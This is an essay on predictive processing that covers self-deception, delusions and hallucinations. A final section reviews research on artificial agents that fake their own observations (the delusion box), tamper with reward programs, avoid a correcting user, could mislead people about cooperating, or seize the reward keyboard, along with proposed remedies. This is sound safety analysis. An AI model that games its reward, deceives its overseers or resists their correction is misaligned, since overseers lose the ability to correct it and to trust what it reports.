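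People can also replace one justification with another when the first stops working. Pliushch describes someone who is too lazy to learn Italian but says that lessons are too expensive. When a pay rise removes this excuse, she says that she has too much work or nobody to practice with. The father, once he can no longer blame the teachers, can decide that the subject never mattered.

The theory describes ambivalence better than Mele's account, in which the self-deceiver is fully confident, but holding several hypotheses isn't peculiar to self-deception. The honest father, at 63%, also holds two. Unlike the self-deceiver, he will revise his estimate when the next report card arrives. Extra instability might explain why the self-deceiver never settles the question, but we would then expect his belief to drift, whereas he keeps returning to the flattering answer. Pliushch acknowledges that a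 theory must explain this constancy and leaves the details to further research.

Pliushch's evidence is also indirect. Researchers have found that running cold water into the ear temporarily reduces unrealistic optimism, and other work suggests that it changes how fast perception alternates in binocular rivalry. She thinks this strengthens the analogy, but concedes that it raises the question of what the mechanism is.

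She suggests that everything an agent does to reduce free energy already expresses motivation, so motivation isn't a separate element that switches on and off. This makes the father's motive harder to find. If the same motive is present in all of his beliefs, it can't explain why he is wrong about his son and right about the bus timetable.

### The neighbor's opinion

Suppose a neighbor has known the boy as long as his father has, was also 90% sure that he was a good student, and has the same opinion of the school. After seeing the same report card, she lowers her confidence to 63%, while the father lowers his only to 81%. If both only reduce prediction error, with the same model, priors and precisions, they should arrive at the same figure.

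A modeler can remove the discrepancy by giving the father a stronger prior that teachers are incompetent. An adjustment like this can be found for almost any belief, which is why *Testable or bust* (Miłkowski and Litwin, 2022) calls predictive processing a universal modeling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom, better understood as a computational framework than as a unifying theory. The adjusted prior may describe the father's bias exactly, and even predict what he will think of the next report card. But it would not explain why he is so suspicious of this teacher when he would have believed her about the neighbor's child.

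## Delusions as misjudged confidence in evidence and belief

The father who explains away bad grades still loses a little confidence in his son, but people with delusions may lose no confidence in their beliefs when faced with contrary evidence. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) describes a woman who believed that a man loved her and intended to propose. She kept believing this even after he told her on the phone that he did not love her and could barely remember who she was.

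Some delusions are pleasant, but someone who thinks that a shopkeeper is poisoning him presumably doesn't want it to be true. Theorists who use predictive processing therefore usually leave wishes out of their explanations and look for a fault in how the brain sets precision.

### The baker's bread

*Models of persecutory delusions* (Diaconescu, Hauke and Borgwardt, 2019) describes an imaginary case of how such a belief might develop. A man buys bread every morning from a baker, who recommends the fresher of two kinds. One day the recommended loaf makes him very ill. The next day the baker confidently recommends the same kind, so the man decides that the baker knows nothing about bread and takes the other. It smells pungent, and he concludes that the baker is trying to poison him. Later the baker recommends a good loaf that other customers are also buying, and the man sees this as part of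 an elaborate plan to regain his trust.

*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviews the standard account of psychosis, which covers states in which people have delusions or hallucinations. According to this account, the brain gives its priors too little precision, its sensory evidence too much, or both. The customer's reaction to the bad loaf illustrates the effect. Suppose he expects the bread to score 8 out of 10, with a variance of 1, and a loaf scores 2. One loaf is weak evidence about a baker, so a sensible customer might give it a variance of 9. By the averaging rule from the cold room, he should now expect 7.4. If he instead gives his expectation a variance of 4 and the loaf a variance of 1, he will expect 3.2.

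The same fault makes trivial events seem to need explaining. In the early phase of schizophrenia, random things that people would normally ignore grab their attention. Bortolotti and Miyazono give the example of someone who notices the colors of the doors along a street, wonders whether there is a reason for the pattern, and comes to believe it is a secret message from an unknown organization.

Sterzer and colleagues cite findings that fit this account. People with psychosis are less susceptible to visual illusions that depend on priors. They are worse than other people at following a smoothly moving target with their eyes, but better at tracking unpredictable changes in its motion. Their brain responses also depend less on whether a stimulus was predictable. However, a meta-analysis by Erickson and colleagues (2017) found no association between symptom severity and one well-known measure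 of this, the response to an odd sound in a regular sequence.

### Does a delusion lower error?

Suppose that small details of the bakery, such as the smell of a loaf or the baker's tone of voice, vary around what the customer expects with a variance of 9, but his brain allows for a variance of only 1. Leaving out the constant, his average surprisal is

½ (9/1 + ln 1) = 4.5

compared with 1.60 for someone who allows for a variance of 9. He can't fix this by changing what he expects on average, because the details stray in both directions.

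If the customer can't lower the precision of his senses, he can add variance elsewhere by believing that the baker is scheming, since a schemer might do anything. If he attributes a variance of 1 to his senses and 8 to the baker's scheming, the total is 9 and his average surprisal falls to 1.60, the same as a healthy person's. If he thought beforehand that the odds were a million to one against a plot, believing in it adds ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, to his total surprisal. But the belief also reduces his surprisal by an average of 2.9 per event, so on average the plot becomes the better explanation after five events.

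In this calculation, which uses invented numbers, the delusion lowers his error as he measures it. It also makes his view of the baker less accurate, so it is self-directed error reduction. But he could have lowered his error just as much by concluding that his senses were unreliable. If he thought the odds against that were a hundred to one, it would have been the better explanation after only two events.

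The standard answer is that he can't easily doubt his senses because misplaced trust in them is the fault, as it was for the driver with the oversensitive warning light. Others think something else must also have gone wrong. Bortolotti and Miyazono explain this "two-factor" theory using the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Most people's bodies respond more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. This difference is missing in people with the Capgras delusion, which may be why a wife seems like a stranger. But it is also missing in people with damage to a region at the front of the brain, and they don't conclude that their wives are impostors.

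Two-factor theorists disagree about whether the second factor is biased reasoning or a failure to give up the belief once it has formed. Sterzer and colleagues reply that imprecise priors could account for both factors, since such priors would alter perception and make outlandish explanations easier to accept. Sterzer and colleagues would still need to explain why the people with brain damage reject the outlandish explanation.

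### From doubt to certainty

Weak priors should make it easy to change the customer's mind about the plot, so Sterzer and colleagues regard the persistence of delusions as an unresolved problem. They suggest that strong priors at high levels, such as beliefs about other people's intentions, might compensate for weak ones at low levels, such as expectations about smells. The customer's belief in the plot would then influence how the bread smells to him. Each false error signal might also remind him of the plot, and recalling it might strengthen the memory.

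Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024), in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, object that strong high-level priors don't explain why some delusions arrive suddenly, as a revelation that ends the search for an explanation. They turn to a general model of inference in which a fast system in the brain learns from experience to make a first guess from an input, and a slower one refines the guess by reducing prediction error. The fast system then adjusts to bring its next guess closer to the refined answer. They illustrate the first guess with the equation 2*x* = 20. Most people immediately answer 10 and struggle to see how the answer could be 0, which it is if *x* stands for a missing digit.

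The slower system reduces error in small steps, so it may settle on an interpretation that has less error than similar ones but not the least error overall. In their example, a speaker makes a mistake during a presentation and sees a colleague smile, which could be friendly or gloating. Suppose interpretations run from 0 (friendly) to 10 (gloating). Error is lowest at 2, has a second, higher low point at 8, and peaks between them at 6. A first guess of 7 will therefore move to 8. If the fast system then moves its first guess halfway toward this result each time, the next guess will be 7.5 and the one after that 7.75. With each smile, the speaker starts farther from the peak, even though the slower system is working normally.

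A person's history affects which guesses are available. Someone who sees a bread knife in a friend's kitchen might infer a threat, as they might when watching a horror film, and weak priors about friends' kitchens would do little to correct the inference. Harding and colleagues suggest that past trauma could make such guesses more likely. Since the fast system could reach an abstract conclusion as quickly as it recognizes a knife, the conclusion might feel like something the person has seen.

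Harding and colleagues call their proposal preliminary, and no one had formally tested it on delusions when they wrote. It best explains delusions based on ambiguous evidence, such as a smile, and has more trouble explaining the woman on the phone. When a man says plainly that he doesn't love her, the prediction error should be large enough to overturn her belief, unless she also discounts what he says.

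In *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) identified 74 published accounts of why delusions last, though only two focused on that question. Many of these accounts explain persistence by the belief's benefits to the person or its effects on their behavior. Finding an explanation brings relief, which rewards the belief. Fear leads people to avoid whatever might prove them wrong, so a customer who changes bakeries because they think the bread is unsafe never finds out that it was safe. But avoidance can't explain delusions in people who continue to see others and hear their objections, and it fits poorly with delusions of grandeur, which need not involve fear.

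Lincoln and colleagues also question whether strong high-level priors are enough to explain delusions. Some people with the Capgras delusion briefly realize that they are mistaken. If high-level beliefs shape perception, this insight should make a patient's wife look familiar again and end the delusion, but it doesn't. Lincoln and colleagues conclude that none of the models satisfactorily explains how people with delusions respond to contrary evidence.

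### Bananas and mushrooms

Corlett and colleagues (2007) looked for false error signals by scanning the brains of people with delusions due to schizophrenia and of a comparison group while both groups learned which foods gave someone an allergic reaction. According to Bortolotti and Miyazono, a region of the right prefrontal cortex in the comparison group was much more active when a prediction failed than when it succeeded. The difference was smaller in the people with delusions, as if their brains signalled an error even when they had predicted correctly.

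A smaller difference could also mean that their brains reacted too little to real surprises. *Delusions and prediction error*, which replies to criticism by Griffiths and colleagues, argues that these studies together show excessive responses to unsurprising events. It finds the clearest evidence in a version of the task that tests for "blocking".

*Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes this version. Participants play an allergist. They see ten times that bananas make a patient ill, and then six times that bananas and mushrooms together do. Because the bananas already predict the illness, the later meals should produce no error, and participants should learn nothing about mushrooms. In many models of learning,

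change in belief = learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

When the outcome and the prediction are both 1, the change is zero. If the brain wrongly registers an error of 0.3 at each meal, and the learning rate for mushrooms is 0.2, their strength will reach 0.36 after six meals, and the participant will begin to suspect them.

In *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, healthy people did this task in a scanner, holding down a button for longer the more confident they were in each prediction. Their error signals correlated with how strongly they held delusion-like beliefs. *Delusions and prediction error* describes the same pattern in healthy people who believed in things like telekinesis and alien abduction. A prefrontal region was generally less active when the second food was redundant than in comparison trials. But some people's brains responded more, and those people learned that the redundant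 food caused the allergy.

These results link stray error signals to unusual beliefs, but the people in these blocking studies were healthy, so the signals alone probably don't produce a delusion. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* acknowledges that the more fundamental challenge to the theory is whether such signals are sufficient to cause delusions. A single fault also may not explain every delusion. In *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024) linked different learning abnormalities to different kinds of belief.

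### Hearing a tone that isn't there

Hallucinations may involve the opposite fault, too much confidence in a prior. Powers, Mathys and Corlett tested this in 2017 with a method Ellson pioneered in the 1940s. People repeatedly see a visual pattern while a faint tone plays, and say whether they can hear the tone. Sometimes the pattern appears without the tone. A person who still reports hearing it has had a "conditioned hallucination".

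Suppose the pattern leads a listener to expect a tone with 70% probability, and what she then hears is three times as likely if there is silence as if there is a tone. Her odds of a tone should be 0.7/0.3 divided by 3, which gives a probability of 44%, so she should report silence. If she gives her expectation double weight by squaring its odds, the probability is 64% and she reports a tone.

People who heard voices had more conditioned hallucinations than people who didn't, and a Bayesian model explained this by stronger priors. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* notes that this was true whether or not the voice-hearers had sought treatment. Sterzer and colleagues add that patients with psychosis who did not hallucinate lacked these strong priors and may even have had weak ones. The task therefore seems to measure a tendency to hallucinate rather than psychosis in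 general.

Later experiments generally reproduce the basic effect. Kafadar and colleagues found it in people at high risk of psychosis, and *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) describes the evidence from this task as consistent across multiple samples. In *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts differ* (2024), del Rio, Kafadar and colleagues gave the task to 66 people with synesthesia, who may see a color when they read a number. They concluded that the mechanisms behind these participants' phantom perceptions differed from those in people who hallucinate.

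Researchers agree less about which prior is too strong. Schmack and colleagues (2017) found that patients with more severe symptoms relied more on prior knowledge, but that expectations created during the experiment influenced patients' behavior less than usual. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* points to expectations that people bring to the experiment. Someone who generally expects to hear speech could hear it in noise without learning anything unusual from the experimenter.

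*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* reports simulations in which a strong prior amounts to learning slowly from new evidence. Models that learned slowly failed the paper's criteria for a promising explanation of hallucinations. Patients with hallucinations also report too many sounds in tasks where a sound is present exactly half the time. If this came from a bias they had before the task, it should fade as they learn the true rate, but it persists.

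The task also differs from what patients usually experience. Jacquet, Dondé and Bortolon (2025), in *Does negative voice content enhance strong priors and conditioned hallucinations?*, point out that the task uses tones, whereas most patients describe hearing voices that say negative things.

### A faulty setting or a wish

Wishes are unlikely to explain why people with unusual beliefs learn too strong a link between mushrooms and an allergy, a link nobody would wish for, or why people who hear voices report too many tones. Ketamine, an anesthetic, can produce false error signals in healthy volunteers, and Sterzer and colleagues describe a study in which amphetamine induced the same bias toward prior beliefs that accompanied hallucinations in patients. If a drug changes how people weigh evidence without first changing what they want, that also supports the idea that the weighting is at fault.

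This evidence is mostly about how strange experiences and beliefs begin. It doesn't explain why the customer suspects poison instead of a bad batch of flour. Lancellotta and Bortolotti (2019), in *Are clinical delusions adaptive?*, observe that motives are central to self-deception but may or may not contribute to a delusion. Even an unpleasant delusion may protect self-esteem, because a man whose life is going badly can blame a persecutor instead of himself.

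Sterzer and colleagues allow that psychotic beliefs may have "a motivated quality". They suggest that a delusion can become part of someone's identity, and that people with delusions may update them as lopsidedly as other people update ordinary beliefs. Lincoln and colleagues report that low self-esteem and anxiety are associated with delusions, but the research rarely establishes which causes which. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026) reports that people update their beliefs faster when a threat is relevant to them. Sensitivity to threats is different from wishing, but this finding suggests that learning depends partly on what matters to the person, even in a simple perceptual task.

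Current evidence favors misjudged confidence as the source of the strange experiences. A motive is still a reasonable explanation for why some people settle on a particular belief and keep it, but researchers have not yet shown that changing the motive changes the delusion.

### Relief and its price

A delusion may do some good if it ends many unexplained errors. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett compared this idea to a shear pin, a metal pin in a boat's engine that breaks when the propeller hits a log, preventing worse damage. They suggested that under extreme stress, whatever normally keeps wishes from influencing beliefs might also break, allowing comforting false beliefs to form. They considered whether delusions might help people survive and reproduce in this way, but rejected the idea.

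Philip Corlett and colleagues defend it, though with a different emergency in mind. They think persistent error signals threaten to disable learning altogether, and a delusion lets the person keep responding to the world. The customer with a surprisal of 4.5 for every detail of the bakery would face this threat. Believing in the plot would at least let him respond by buying his bread somewhere else.

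Diaconescu and colleagues cite a finding that about half of patients with persecutory delusions in a first episode of psychosis have well-being as low as that of the bottom 2% of the general population. Such delusions also increase the risk of violence, suicidal thoughts and relapse. Lincoln and colleagues list isolation and the loss of relationships and work as further harms.

These figures don't refute Corlett, because they don't show how the same patients would fare if they had the false error signals but no delusion to explain them. Nobody can observe that directly. Researchers could still measure whether uncertainty and distress fall when a delusion forms, but Lincoln and colleagues found little research that tests such mechanisms. Any relief may also be temporary. Lancellotta and Bortolotti think that delusions in depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder may help psychologically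 for a short time but do harm in the long run. They doubt that a single answer will hold for all delusions.

A delusion also brings relief only if the state it replaces was worse. A belief in a poisoner replaces confusion with fear, and it can create new errors when the supposed poisoner behaves kindly. Harding and colleagues mention a theory in which delusions become fixed because they fail to predict events so often that the person learns to ignore new evidence. On that theory, a delusion can last without ever reducing error very much.

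### Beliefs that protect themselves

Some beliefs resist evidence in people whose brains are working normally. In *When people hold weird beliefs and can't give them up*, Kaltenboeck (2016) argues that brain malfunction can't fully explain strange, rigid beliefs, because they are far more common than psychotic disorders. He calls some of these beliefs "hijacking beliefs" and uses belief in the supernatural as his main example.

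You can't check for an invisible, all-powerful god the way you can look down to check for coffee on your shirt. A child who hears about this god from trusted parents may give the belief high precision, and little that she later sees will contradict it. The belief may also come with advice about whom to trust, so that she treats critics as unreliable and seeks out other believers. The belief may also affect what she perceives. Merckelbach and van de Ven told people that a recording of white noise might contain a faint version of "White Christmas", and almost a third heard the song, although it wasn't there.

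A belief that is compatible with any evidence can still lose support, though. Suppose an honest baker sells a good loaf 95% of the time, while a plotter who might do anything does so 50% of the time. After ten good loaves in a row, the evidence favors honesty by (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 613 to 1. The vague belief loses support because, like one with an inflated variance, it spreads its probability over many outcomes. The customer can protect his belief in a plot by making it more specific. If he thinks the baker is plotting to regain his trust, he should expect good loaves as often as he would from an honest baker, so ten good loaves favor neither explanation. Similarly, ordinary events don't count against belief in a god who leaves them alone.

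Kaltenboeck describes his account as speculative, but it can explain why some beliefs last without assuming a faulty precision setting. It is less useful for explaining how delusions start. People usually learn religious beliefs from others who share them, whereas the customer probably didn't learn his belief about the baker from his family. A fault may start a delusion, and the delusion's content may then help sustain it after the fault has gone.

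### Can weak and strong priors explain everything?

Proponents of the theory have used weak priors to explain how delusions begin and strong priors to explain why they last. They have also used both to explain hearing voices. In the weak-prior account, the brain fails to predict its own inner speech and attributes the words to someone else, while in the strong-prior account it expects speech so strongly that it hears words in noise. Harding and colleagues warn that such additions make the framework seem able to accommodate anything. Miłkowski and Litwin make a similar criticism of predictive processing in general.

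Sterzer and colleagues agree that a theory flexible enough to explain everything would be of little use. They reply that priors can be weak at one level of the brain's hierarchy and strong at another, and can change as an illness develops. A strong expectation of speech might make noise sound like a voice, while a weak prediction of one's own actions makes the voice seem to belong to someone else.

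Some evidence supports separate levels. Davies and colleagues found that, among healthy people looking at ambiguous images, those prone to hallucinations relied more on prior knowledge of both the overall scene and its details, while those prone to delusions relied less on knowledge of the details. Another study found that people prone to delusions relied less on priors in perceptual decisions but not in cognitive ones. Lincoln and colleagues ask why a fault in weighting would affect only certain levels, or even have opposite effects at different ones, and why it wouldn't distort many more beliefs.

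The reply works only if researchers say in advance which priors should be weak and when. If priors can be weak, normal or strong at each of two levels in each of two stages of illness, there are 81 possible combinations, and a theorist who chooses among them afterward can fit almost any result.

Diaconescu and colleagues propose a game and predict in advance how people will play it. A player bets on a lottery with help from an adviser, whose information is right 80% of the time but who sometimes profits from misleading the player. The researchers predict that people at high risk of psychosis will overreact whenever advice turns out to be right or wrong, and so never form a stable view of the adviser. They predict that people with established persecutory delusions will expect to be misled, think that the adviser's intentions rarely change, and ignore advice that proves helpful.

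They also state a rival hypothesis, that precision is normal and people with persecutory delusions give more weight to misleading advice than to helpful advice. To see whether suspicion of other people is essential, researchers can repeat the game with blindfolded advisers who draw advice from a deck of cards and so can't intend to mislead anyone. Following the same high-risk people over time would be the most demanding test. If those who develop delusions become quicker to change their minds about the adviser as their delusions become more fixed, the account is wrong about the stages.

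## Artificial agents that can fake their own observations

The customer who suspected his baker could not change how the bread smelled to him. An artificial agent might be able to change its own observations, because they are signals in hardware and software that it could learn to alter. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what four ideal agents would do if they had this ability. They concluded that three of the four would feed themselves false observations, including one whose only aim is to predict correctly.

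### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where events take place, and a "delusion box", which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. Each action has one part that acts on the inner environment and another that is a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control of its own input.

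All four agents are versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it, but a lack of intelligence can't explain its choices.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Would it use the box? |
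|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1 that comes with each observation | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations early |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

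Suppose the reward-seeking agent assigns probability p to the box existing, and would earn an average reward of r by not using the box if it existed. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since the reward can't exceed 1 even without a box. Using the box is therefore better when p is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists. The agent can become as sure as necessary by exploring, so it will eventually use the box for any r below 1.

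The goal-seeking agent can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If it could fake the right observations in two steps but would need six to actually reach the goal, a 1 in 16 chance that the box exists is enough to make trying the box at least as worthwhile as pursuing the goal.

The reward-seeking agent can falsify its rewards without changing its other observations, so it still receives accurate information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they lose that information.

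### Predicting a signal one has written

Of the four agents, the prediction-seeking one is most like an error-minimizing mind. Each wrong prediction lets it rule out at least half of the remaining environments, by weight, so it makes at most roughly as many errors as there are bits in the shortest program for its environment. A world that takes a million bits to describe could therefore cause up to a million errors. Learning that a box exists takes far fewer errors, because many possible environments contain one and the agent needn't know which of them it is in. Once it is fairly sure the box exists, it can program the box to produce a predictable signal and stop making errors.

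The agent that blamed its thermometer lowered the surprisal of one reading, but doing so would have raised its surprisal over many readings. An agent with a delusion box avoids this problem because it confidently predicts the signal it has programmed and is right every time. It hasn't distorted a belief or a precision, so this is not self-directed error reduction.

An agent with a delusion box, which lets it fake its own observations, resembles the agent in the dark room. The usual answer to the dark-room objection is that an animal that expects to eat would be surprised by a long stay in the dark. That answer fails here because, with a delusion box, the animal could give itself the taste of food and the feeling of a full stomach.

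An agent that fakes its own observations would also starve. Ring and Orseau consider a similar danger, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program. In their example, it can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and lets the world's real signals through, which would cause many prediction errors. The agent therefore has a reason to protect itself, but it can't see threats while it is faking its observations. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" because the agent needs information about the world to live longer, but makes prediction errors while gathering it.

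A prediction-seeking agent that fakes its observations should look outside only if the steps it expects to gain outnumber the prediction errors it will make by looking. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being replaced at each step, so it can expect about 100 steps of perfect prediction. If looking causes ten errors but halves the danger, the agent can expect about 200 steps and should look. If looking would gain it only five steps, it does better not to look. A reward-seeking agent doesn't face this tradeoff, because it can give itself the full reward for as long as its program is intact. Under the same threat, it comes to act like an agent whose only goal is survival.

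### Seeking surprises

The knowledge-seeking agent seeks the prediction errors that the prediction-seeking agent avoids. It tries to make its history of observations as improbable as possible under its prior, which is the same as ruling out as many environments as it can. Suppose the environments that contain a box have a combined prior probability of 1/8. The agent could produce the same programmed signal in all of them, so the probability of its history can't fall below 1/8 however long it watches that signal. Observing the inner environment can lower the probability much further, toward the prior probability of the true environment.

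Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its environment when it plans, and they expect that a version that has to learn its environment would behave similarly. Seeking knowledge in this sense also has the weakness that the agent might spend its life tossing coins, because a long record of coin tosses is extremely improbable too.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for general artificial intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that such agents are too specialized and looks for a remedy that would work for many different goals. A robot meant to clean a kitchen, for example, needs a goal that depends on the state of the kitchen.

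### Caring about what is in the kitchen

When Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his mental model of them, which includes his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A delusion that hid their real state would make it harder for him to look after them, so he has a reason to avoid it. He proposes that an artificial agent should likewise learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the state of the modeled environment instead of from its observations.

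He tests the idea on a toy environment with three on-off variables. They run through a repeating sequence that has a 1% chance of being disrupted at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It could overwrite what it sees, but then it would lose its place in the sequence. After 69 steps without looking, there is an even chance that at least one disruption has occurred. The agent therefore does not overwrite its observations.

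This result depends on the disruptions. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no extra value on continuing to observe. His examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

The remedy assumes that designers can describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent has to find what corresponds to "John Smith" and to his health in its model. If nothing does, the agent fails or has to keep looking. The model must also be accurate, though *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that inaccurate models cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

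Designers of active inference agents similarly choose whether to define preferences over observations or over states of the world. A delusion box will satisfy the coffee drinker if she prefers the taste and warmth of coffee, but not if she prefers to have coffee and her model correctly represents what the box does.

### Paths from action to reward

To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In simplified form, an agent's actions can affect its reward along these paths:

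- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward program → reward
- action → sensor → observation → reward

Designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world. The agent can have a reason to influence its reward program or sensor only if its actions can affect that component and the component affects its reward. Breaking either link removes the incentive. Even with both links in place, the agent may still have no reason to interfere. For example, an agent whose program already gives every state the maximum reward would gain nothing by rewriting it.

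The main example is a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Visiting the user corrects this, but the agent can also flip the sign of either value by stepping on a certain tile. If the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, an ordinary reward-maximizing agent will set both values to +1 and push all three objects into the goal area, for a reward of 3.

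As a remedy, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed having the agent judge every plan by its current reward program. Under that program, delivering the diamond loses a point, even if the program has changed by the time the diamond arrives. The agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting the program, and its best plan is to deliver the two rocks for a reward of 2.

This can also make the agent resist correction. If it foresees that visiting the user would lead it to deliver only the diamond, which is worth −1 under its present program, it will avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent loses this incentive if it plans as though its present program will control all its future actions. It then neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the program from accidents or to let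 the user change it.

Both designs assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The program must also score states of the world rather than its own future contents.

Another remedy is for the agent to treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the user, which it can learn about but can't change. The designers then have to specify how the user's behavior relates to what the user wants. The agent can't correct this specification from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. The agent might also gather evidence in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

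### Rewards based on beliefs

Protecting the reward program doesn't help if the program receives false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

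If the agent and the reward program share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see where it is going. If they have separate cameras, it can fool the reward program without losing any information.

In principle, designers could solve the problem by basing rewards on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In this grid, they could reward the agent only if it steps up, steps right and then stops, but a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly.

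Everitt and colleagues also consider computing rewards from the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard suggested. The agent has seen the real diamonds and can later remove the pictures from its lens, so a model that predicts the agent's future observations well must track where the real diamonds are. If the reward depends on that model, the agent gets no reward for taping up pictures.

However, the agent could now cheat by changing its model until it believed the goal area was full of diamonds. The remedy is the same as for the reward program. If the agent judges every plan by its present model, it will predict that changing the model would produce a false belief and no extra diamonds. If it also plans as though the present model will guide all its future actions, it has no incentive to influence the model at all.

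Rewarding an agent according to its beliefs works only if the reward program reads those beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in a particular state as (0.9, 0.1) and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9), so a program written for one would misread the other. An agent could exploit such misreadings by adopting beliefs that the program wrongly scores as success. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, or its beliefs won't contain that information.

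The design depends on keeping beliefs separate from preferences, which is also what stops an active inference agent from believing that its goals are already met. If training adjusted the beliefs to increase reward, this protection would disappear.

### A picture on the lens and a belief in the head

The agent that tapes a picture to its lens changes something outside its model, whereas the father who blames his son's teacher changes something inside his. In both cases, the score no longer depends on the situation it was supposed to measure, so the agent collects reward without getting diamonds and the father stays confident in his son without seeing good grades.

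But the agent can know what it has done. It could say where the real diamonds were if someone asked, and removing the picture would restore the connection between reward and diamonds. The father has no undistorted belief to go back to. A second camera would expose the picture, but a second teacher's report might not help the father, because he would interpret it using the same distorted assumptions.

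This is also why basing rewards on beliefs protects against fake observations but not against self-deception. It works because the agent doesn't deceive itself about what it believes is true. If people in the shock experiments were calmer when they believed they were safe, their beliefs were rewarding them without the safeguard that Everitt and colleagues add. The distinction between the two is less clear for an agent that can erase its own memory, since it could tape up a picture of diamonds and then forget that they are fake.

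### Assuming the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) propose a remedy for agents that are unsure what their reward depends on. Suppose human operators type in an agent's reward. The reward might be whatever number someone types, or it might reflect how satisfied the operators are. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as the operators report their satisfaction honestly.

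Suppose the agent thinks these hypotheses are equally likely and has 11 steps left. Honest work earns 0.8 per step under either hypothesis. Taking over the keyboard earns 1 per step if reward depends on the typed number, and 0 if it depends on the operators' satisfaction. An agent that tries this once, and returns to honest work if it fails, will earn 11 in the first case and 8 in the second. The average is 9.5, compared with 8.8 for honest work throughout, so an ordinary Bayesian agent should try taking over the keyboard.

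Cohen and Hutter's agent instead chooses the plan with the best worst case across its most probable models of the world. It selects these models by adding them in order, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. Here the worst cases are 8 for taking over the keyboard and 8.8 for honest work, so the agent works honestly.

They also prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing any event that has never happened, even if the designers never thought to forbid it. For any such event, there is a model that matches the true environment so far but predicts zero reward forever once the event occurs. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this model, so the agent keeps it under consideration. The proof assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true environment and is rich enough to detect the event.

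A pessimistic agent may also avoid useful actions, like the simulated gambler who stopped playing and learned nothing more about either arm. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose actions for it when the agent thinks the mentor might do much better. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. However, computing the agent's choices is intractable except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter call their argument about the keyboard informal and don't claim it settles the matter.

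### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The reward-seeking agents discussed so far maximize reward by definition. But in 2022, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a system with reward need not make it pursue reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza.

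Turner argues that reward changes a network during training, and that the network need not end up valuing it. If a robot is rewarded for fetching diamonds and never touches its reward program, training strengthens whatever led it to the diamonds, but not a tendency to tamper. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior directly without giving it a model of the environment for planning. The objection challenges the assumption that trained networks will behave like AIXI. It doesn't refute what Ring and Orseau say about AIXI itself, which does plan with models of its environment.

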